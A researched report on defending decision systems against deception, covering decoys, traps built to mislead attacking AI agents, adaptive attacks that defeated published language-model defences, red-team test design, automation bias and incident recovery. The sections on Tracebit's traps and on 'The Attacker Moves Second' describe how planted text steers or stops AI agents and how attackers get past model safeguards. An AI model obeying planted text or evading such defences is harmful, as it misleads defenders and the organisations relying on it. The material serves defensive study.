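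Decoys also need some upkeep. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file, so the organisation has to exempt them, and an intruder who takes over one of those programs is then exempt too. Someone must keep a secret list of the decoys and remove them from the data before training a model, or the organisation will poison it. Decoys protect mainly against people who break in to rewrite a baseline or learn the scoring rules. They don't catch a smuggler who lies on a customs form, because the smuggler never opens the customs office's files.

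Intruders may check whether a record is genuine before using it. By 2018 researchers had identified 7,605 decoy computers on the internet (Gans, 2026). In *Calibrated Bait*, an economic model of the contest between defenders and intruders, Gans shows that a defender who plants as many decoys as intruders will tolerate also gives them the strongest reason to check.

Suppose an intruder gains $1,000 by using a genuine access key and loses $1,000 by using a decoy. If half the keys are decoys, using one at random breaks even on average, so the intruder would pay up to $500 for a test that perfectly identifies decoys. If the test costs $100, the intruder will use it only if decoys make up more than 10% of the keys. To discourage testing, a company with 100 genuine keys would therefore plant about 11 decoys instead of 100.

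The availability of a test that takes few resources therefore helps the intruder, even if nobody uses it. It also makes alerts misleading. With 11 decoys instead of 100, an intruder who tries every key sets off far fewer alerts, but the genuine keys are no safer. Gans concludes that alerts can fall without any fall in attacks on real resources, so a month with few alerts is not evidence that the decoys are deterring intruders.

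### Traps that mislead attacking AI agents

Intruders increasingly use AI agents, which explore a network and try out attacks on their own. These agents seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that the security company Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive said that well-placed deception could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but warned that a capable attacker may still recognise it. Decoys also slowed and confused experienced human testers in experiments that Ferguson-Walter (2022) summarises in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*.

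A decoy normally only raises an alarm, but some researchers want it to obstruct the attack too. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed exploiting the weaknesses of language models to misdirect attacking agents or trap them in loops. The largest published test of this idea is *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Tracebit calls its traps context bombs, a name from earlier experiments described in its *Context Bombs* (2026), in which short planted texts triggered a model's own safety rules and made it stop. Most of the newer traps instead plant false information that wastes an agent's time or steers it away from real targets.

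Tracebit built a simulated company in Amazon's cloud, with real weaknesses for an agent to exploit. Each agent began with limited access and had two hours to explore. There were nine possible objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit tested seven models with each of nine traps separately, with all nine together and with ordinary decoys only, making about ten runs of each combination and 773 in total. It excluded runs in which the model refused the task or a technical fault stopped the run, because including them could have made the traps look more effective.

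| | Ordinary decoys only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that did so within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Cost of using the model, per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

A single trap produced much of this effect. It was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys, which Bell and Whaley would call repackaging. With this trap, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for four of the models. Some agents accepted the report as true and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. Another trap only delayed the model GLM 5.3, which still reached an objective in all ten runs but took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first, instead of four.

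The traps worked much less well on OpenAI's Astra, which reached an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in place, compared with three of ten for Anthropic's Opus. With only ten runs each, these rates are rough, and Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. But Tracebit also reports that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in future models' training data. An attacker can also run several agents at once and needs only one to succeed.

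The rise in cost matters little, because $31 is still trivial for someone stealing a company's data. The delay is more useful, as long as somebody responds to the alarms during it. Agents seem to set off alarms reliably. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that an attack program touched a decoy in all 59 runs, mostly within five minutes.

These are a vendor's tests of its own kind of product, but the design has some strengths. Tracebit compares each model with a control that has the same instructions and time limit, and starts every run in a fresh copy of the environment. It also reports that some agents identified the cloud as fake, some found access left behind by earlier agents, and some completed attacks that the scoring program failed to count. Any organisation that builds a test range should expect similar problems.

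The bigger gap is that every agent received the same task, so the tests did not include an attacker who had studied the traps and told the agent to distrust them. False reports can also mislead the defender's own staff and AI assistants. An assistant that treated the fake security report as real might advise the company not to protect its most valuable data.

Decoys may remain uncommon even if they work, because busy security teams tend to put required measures first. Zeltser (2026), an enthusiast who has watched several waves of interest fade, has not seen decoys become mandatory in the main security standards, contracts or insurance policies. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser suggests adding them to projects that already have the team's attention, such as managing passwords or AI agents.

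### Why old attacks make a defence look good

Developers often test a defence on past attacks, which are the easiest to collect. They may have tuned the defence against those same attacks, so the test may overstate how well it would handle new ones. An organisation's records also contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. If half of past attacks went unnoticed, a detector that catches 90% of the recorded ones may catch as few as 45% of the total.

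An average detection rate over old attacks also hides gaps. A detector that always catches 19 of 20 known methods scores 95% in a test that uses them equally, but an adversary can find the method it misses within 20 attempts and then use it every time.

In the October 2025 tests reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of 12 published language-model defences failed against adaptive attackers. Developers had typically tested such defences on fixed lists of attacks that had worked against earlier models, or with general-purpose attack software and little computing power. Against two of the defences, only about 1% of the attacks on a fixed list succeeded, but more than 95% did once the researchers adapted them to the defence. In a contest with over 500 participants, people got past the defences in every scenario, while the fixed list of attacks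 failed in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have regularly used variants of known attacks to break published defences against adversarial images and poisoned data. Automated attacks worked best against image models, but at the time of the tests skilled people were still better than software at finding weaknesses in language models. Organisations should therefore use people as well as software to test language models.

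Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much an attack would cost. A defence that fails such a test may still stop a thief with only $500 to spend. An organisation has to measure that cost for itself, because only it knows what its adversaries stand to gain.

### A plan for testing a defence

The most informative test is to pay people to deceive the system. For the customs office, it might run as follows.

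1. The office decides which wrong decision matters most, such as letting a container of contraband through unopened, and estimates what that is worth to a smuggler.
2. It hires a team that did not build the defence, gives it a fixed budget and time limit, and explains exactly how the defence works. A bonus for each success gives the team a reason to keep trying after its first ideas fail.
3. The team begins with the access of an ordinary shipper. In a second round, it gets the access that a bribed employee would have.
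4. A referee mixes the team's fake cases with real ones and keeps the only list of which are which. Inspectors know that tests take place, but not when.
5. When the test is over, the referee removes the fake cases from the office's records, so that no model learns from them.

Mixing real and fake cases lets the office measure missed attacks and false alarms together. A detector that flagged everything would catch every fake but also stop every honest shipper. The fakes should be rare, because inspectors who see one every hour will look harder than usual.

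The opposing team must also be free to surprise the defenders. At Zhurihe, decoys exposed a weakness in the attackers' targeting because the side using them was trying to win rather than following a script.

If the office catches all 60 fake containers, it can be 95% confident only that the team's methods succeed less than about 5% of the time. The test doesn't cover methods the team didn't try, but random audits of real containers can reveal some of those.

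The office should record the cost of the first successful deception separately from the cost of repeating it. Suppose the team spends $40,000 finding a way through and then $200 on each container it sends. The average cost over 100 containers is $600 each, which hides the high initial cost. If contraband is worth $10,000 a container, a smuggler with the same costs needs five successful containers to make a profit.

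Whether the smuggler gets that far depends on how quickly the office discovers the deception. A smuggler who sends one container a month loses $800 if the office catches the scheme after four successful containers, but makes $18,800 if six get through. The office can therefore defend itself by finding deceptions sooner, even if it cannot make the first one any harder.

The office must count deceptions that nobody discovered. If it found six of ten after an average of five days, reporting a discovery time of five days would be badly misleading, because that figure leaves out the four it missed. It would do better to report that it found 60% before the test ended, and how long those six took to find.

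The office should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the threshold or a major data source. If a new team succeeds more often, the defence may have become weaker, or the team may simply be better. Rerunning some of the previous team's attacks helps to separate these explanations, because a defence that now fails against attacks it used to stop has got worse.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on both the tools and the teams for such tests. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, produced several public tools, including Armory, which lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences under the same conditions. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started, and a collection of photographs of adversarial patterns in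 real places. These tools make it easier to repeat a test and compare results. But the attacks in a public library soon become dated, so a defence that withstands them still needs to be tested by a team that adapts its attacks.

DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to build a team that tests military AI by attacking it. The team is meant to work under realistic battlefield conditions, combining attacks on the AI model with physical, cyber and electronic methods. The programme aims to produce a working team with tested methods rather than a new defence. Armed forces have good reason to keep secret any weaknesses the team finds, so outsiders may never learn how often it succeeds.

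## Human review, fallback and recovery

Even a well-tested defence misses some deceptions, and many organisations count on human reviewers to catch them. Reviewers can do this only if they are willing to disagree with the machine and have something to check its output against. The organisation also needs a plan for the deceptions reviewers miss.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms: errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Adversaries who conceal data exploit errors of omission, because the machine then has nothing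 to report.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have fallen by about 28 points.

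All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias, but the trial suggests that awareness alone does not prevent it.

Kahn and colleagues found a smaller effect among future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. On the easier pictures, where the cadets could check the advice by eye, they switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it was wrong. The rate was 18% among 702 young people with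 some university education who had taken the same test in 2022.

Both rates probably understate the problem, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the other group 52%, hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice made cadets give up a correct answer about 11% of the time, and the others about 35%. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

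Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias because volunteers have little reason to check the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fits that pattern. In 560 assessments of tissue samples, medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes with the AI's help. Time pressure did not make them switch to the AI's wrong judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

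A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An adversary could exploit this by leaving a system alone until its users trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

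### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who looks only at the system's display is unlikely to detect false data, because the display shows the same false data. Suppose a bank clerk reviews 1,000 payments that the model has approved, including 50 frauds that thieves have made to look like honest payments on the clerk's screen. The clerk will reject about the same share of each. If that share is 2%, the clerk stops one fraud and 19 honest payments.

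A clerk who phoned every cardholder and reached 80% of them would stop 40 of the 50 frauds, but this would take too long. The screen gives no clue about whom to phone, so the clerk should choose at random, and 100 calls would stop about four frauds.

Ships' officers face the same problem. Shaw (2025), in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, points out that an electronic chart shows the ship's satellite position so precisely that mariners find it compelling even when they suspect an error. Admiralty (2025), a British supplier of nautical charts, recommends checks that do not use the satellites, such as taking bearings on landmarks or comparing the charted depth with the echo sounder. If the chart shows 40 metres of water and the echo sounder measures 15, the crew knows something is wrong without needing to understand spoofing.

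Such checks have to be easy. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that the system's explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations help even less against deception, because an accurate explanation of how the model reached its decision will not reveal that the data was false.

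Reviewers may also miss more errors when rejecting a result creates extra work for them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. An organisation could therefore let reviewers reject a result with one click and have someone else correct it.

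A second opinion from other models can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's suggestions, half of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The traffic light would fail against an adversary whose forged record also reached the other models.

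Writing down their own judgement before they see the machine's output may also help reviewers. The cadets and the tissue experts did this and usually kept their correct answers, while the radiologists, who saw the suggestion with the image, did far worse. The tasks were too different for this comparison to prove much.

### Putting deception on the list of explanations

A reviewer who finds a discrepancy still has to explain it. Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, developed an eight-step method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

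Suppose an environmental regulator uses software to choose which factories to inspect, based on readings from pollution monitors that the factories run themselves. One factory's readings fall by half, so the software moves it to the bottom of the list.

The analyst first lists the possible explanations. The factory may really have cut its pollution, its monitor may be faulty, or the factory may be diluting the samples with clean water before the monitor measures them. Next, the analyst lists the evidence, including any expected evidence that is missing. The analyst then puts both lists in a table and decides, row by row, how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

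| Evidence | Real reduction | Faulty monitor | Diluted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readings arrive on time and in the right format | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The factory has announced a new filter | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The monitor measured a test solution correctly last week | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| The regulator's own samples from the river show as much pollution as before | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

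In the fourth step, the analyst reconsiders the explanations and removes evidence that fits all of them equally well, such as the first row. In the fifth, the analyst works down each column and tries to reject explanations instead of confirming them. The explanation with the least evidence against it, here dilution, ranks highest.

In the sixth step, the analyst asks which few pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on, and whether they could be mistaken or planted. Only the river samples count against a real reduction, and another factory upstream could have caused the pollution in them. In the seventh step, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, not just the most likely one. In the eighth, the analyst says what future evidence would change the conclusion. The regulator could sample the river just above and just below the factory, or make a surprise visit and take water from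 the pipe before it reaches the monitor.

Including deception among the explanations changes what the other evidence supports. If the table had only the first two explanations, the announcement of a new filter would support a real reduction. Once the table includes dilution, the announcement no longer distinguishes between the two leading explanations, because a dishonest factory would announce a filter too.

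However, "someone is deceiving us" is too vague to go in the table. It fits any evidence, so a method that works by rejecting explanations could never reject it. The analyst has to specify who is deceiving the regulator and how. Dilution is specific enough, since finding clean water in the pipe upstream of the monitor would rule it out. Heuer also warned against dismissing deception just because nobody has found signs of it, as a competent deceiver would leave few.

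### Whether the method improves judgement

Intelligence agencies teach Heuer's method widely, but most experiments have found little benefit. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a test with 50 intelligence analysts on a task that had a statistically correct answer. The analysts who had trained in the method and used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, worked much better and cut the average error by 61%.

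Part of the problem may be that analysts do not follow the method closely. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found in 2019 that trained analysts skipped some of the steps. They also found mixed evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Martha Whitesmith found no reduction in another experiment published that year. In a 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced the bias, but only in people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

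In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel came closest to reproducing the conditions of deception by giving 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. Again, the people who used the method did no better than those who did not.

These were short exercises in weighing evidence. They did not test whether listing deception as a possibility makes analysts notice a deception they would otherwise have overlooked, which is the main reason to use the method here. An organisation can reasonably use the table as a checklist and a record of its reasoning, but it should get the probabilities by averaging several people's independent estimates.

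### Deciding when to commit

Heuer's method leaves the analyst to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes an explicit rule. Software scores each explanation, and the organisation commits to the leading one only if its score reaches a threshold, which rises with the stakes, and exceeds the score of every incompatible rival by a set margin.

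In Pareschi's example, a company tries to explain an intrusion into its network. Organised crime scores 0.832, state espionage 0.812, and a state imitating criminals 0.799. All three pass the threshold of 0.75, but organised crime leads by only 0.020, far less than the required margin of 0.10. The software therefore reports the case as undecided and lists evidence that would help, such as whether the intruders try to make money from their access.

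Pareschi acknowledges that an adversary who understands the rule can defeat it, either by planting evidence for a false explanation until it passes both tests or by keeping several explanations so closely matched that the defender never commits to one. The example is also invented, and the software can only score explanations that someone has proposed.

When an adversary manipulates data to stall a decision, a defender can limit the damage by setting a deadline and choosing an action that makes sense under every remaining explanation. For example, a regulator who cannot tell whether a factory's monitor is faulty or the factory is cheating should take a surprise sample.

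### Responding in order

The regulator can start to respond before it has proof.

1. It lowers the weight of the suspect channel. Suppose 90% of clean factories and 10% of dirty ones have low readings. A low reading then multiplies the odds that a factory is clean by nine. If 30% of dirty factories falsify their readings, 37% of dirty factories will have low ones, and the multiplier falls to about 2.4.
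2. It switches to a fallback that does not use the monitors, such as choosing factories by size and past inspections, plus some at random.
3. It preserves the evidence by copying the raw readings, the model, its settings and the access logs, and recording a hash of each copy. The first two steps should change only settings, because deleting the false readings would destroy evidence.
4. It finds the decisions that used the false data. The search should go back to the last independent check that the channel passed, not to the day when somebody became suspicious. If the software made 4,000 decisions in that time, the regulator can rerun them without the suspect readings. Staff can then start with the ones that come out differently.
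5. It restores the model from a trusted copy, or retrains it on trusted data.
6. It informs those affected, including people who live downstream and other agencies that used the readings.

If the pollution could make any of these people ill, the regulator should warn them at once. Under EU data protection law, an organisation whose security failure let someone alter personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

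The fourth step is practical only if the organisation recorded which data each decision used. If the factory has a record of compliance only because the software skipped the factory, the organisation should also look for later decisions that relied on that record.

### Restoring or retraining the model

A backup is useful only if it predates the deception. Suppose the regulator keeps daily copies of its model and data for 30 days, but discovers the false readings 100 days after they began. Every copy it holds then contains them. If it kept one copy a month for two years, it would store 24 copies instead of 30, and would have a clean one made at most a month before the deception began.

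Restoring an old model also discards what the newer one learned from honest data. The regulator can keep more of this by retraining on the old data plus newer records that it has checked, but this takes longer. Large models may be too expensive to retrain, and an organisation that bought its model has to rely on the supplier. An organisation that trained a separate model on each group of sources and lets the models vote only needs to retrain the models whose groups contained false data. Training the existing model further on correct examples is quicker, but may leave a hidden trigger in place.

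Before the restored model takes over, the regulator should test it on its own verified examples and run it alongside the fallback for a few weeks. The regulator also has to close the route the adversary used. If the factory can still dilute its samples, the restored model will learn from the same false readings.

### Exposing a deception or watching it

When a defender acts openly on a deception, the adversary learns that it has been found. Suppose a ring runs 20 fake shops, each stealing $1,000 a week, and the bank has identified four. If the bank closes those four immediately, the ring may change its methods at the other 16. If it watches them for three weeks, they steal another $12,000, but the bank may see where the money goes and find more shops. If a shop would otherwise operate for six months, finding and closing one more after three weeks prevents about $23,000 in theft, which is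 more than the $12,000 lost by waiting.

An organisation should act immediately if waiting could injure someone, because the harm from a wrong dose can't be refunded the way a bank customer's loss can. Watching can also become an excuse for inaction, as when Israeli officials, to protect their sources, held back on the night before the Hamas attack. Anyone who decides to watch should first set a date, or an amount of loss, at which they will stop watching.

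As a middle course, the defender can quietly stop relying on the false data. The bank could accept the shops' payments as usual but delay paying the money out. This limits the loss, though the ring will notice eventually.

US law enforcement agencies sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect account open during an investigation, though FinCEN's guidance leaves the decision to the bank. US law also prohibits banks from telling customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity, which limits what banks can disclose in the sixth step.

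### Fallbacks that people have practised

A fallback works only if people can still use it, so shipping companies facing Iranian jamming have been retraining crews in traditional navigation, Harding reports. Practice matters partly because it makes officers faster. At 15 knots, a ship travels 2.5 nautical miles in the ten minutes a practised officer takes to work out its position by hand, and 7.5 nautical miles in the half hour that an officer who is out of practice might need.

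Crews also have to practise recognising when to switch, because satellite interference may not set off any alarm. The Mission to Seafarers' *Prepare for the unexpected* advises them to look for sudden jumps in position and mismatches with the radar.

Some backups depend on the system they are supposed to replace. *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (Yachting Monthly, 2026) reports that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised the whole maritime sector in October 2026 to plan for working without satellite navigation. The article also mentions a 2025 survey that found ships' emergency communication systems rely on satellite positioning and timing. A crew that lost satellite navigation might therefore also have trouble calling for help.

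The people who most need a fallback may also be somewhere planners don't expect. British government research from 2023 estimated that a week without satellite navigation would cost the country's maritime industry £1.5 billion. Ports accounted for £1.31 billion of this and shipping for £183 million, so a plan that covered only ships would miss most of the loss.

An office can practise by working without its software for one day every few months. It should count how many cases the staff complete and how many test cases they get wrong. If they can handle only 60% of the usual number, managers can decide in advance which cases will wait.

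### How an adversary can exploit the fallback

An adversary may deliberately set off an alarm because the fallback is easier to deceive. The navigation specialist Faragher explained to Yachting Monthly that some attacks on satellite navigation work this way. The attacker first jams the real signals, which makes the receiver search for satellites again. While searching, most current receivers accept anything that resembles a satellite signal, so they lock on to the attacker's stronger false one.

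Suppose a customs office uses a model that normally catches 90% of contraband containers. When the model is unavailable, the office falls back on opening 5% of all containers at random, which catches 5% of the contraband. A smuggler who forces the office onto the fallback for a day, perhaps by sending obviously bad data through one of its data channels, raises the chance of getting a container through from 10% to 95%.

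Repeated false alarms can also lead a defender to abandon a reliable channel. An adversary who cannot falsify an accurate sensor's readings might make the sensor look faulty, so that the defender gives those readings less weight.

The office can make this less rewarding with a stronger fallback. For example, it could hold containers that can wait and open a larger share of the rest. But holding everything would suit an adversary who only wants to disrupt the port. If a day's delay costs $100 per container, a false alarm that holds 1,000 containers for a day would cost their owners $100,000. The office should therefore hold only containers whose scores depended on the suspect channel.

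The office could also require confirmation from a second channel before switching completely, and give the suspect channel less weight in the meantime. This makes false alarms harder to cause but delays the response to a real attack. Once the normal system is running again, the office should use it to recheck the containers that passed during the fallback, starting with those from any shipper who sent unusually many that day.
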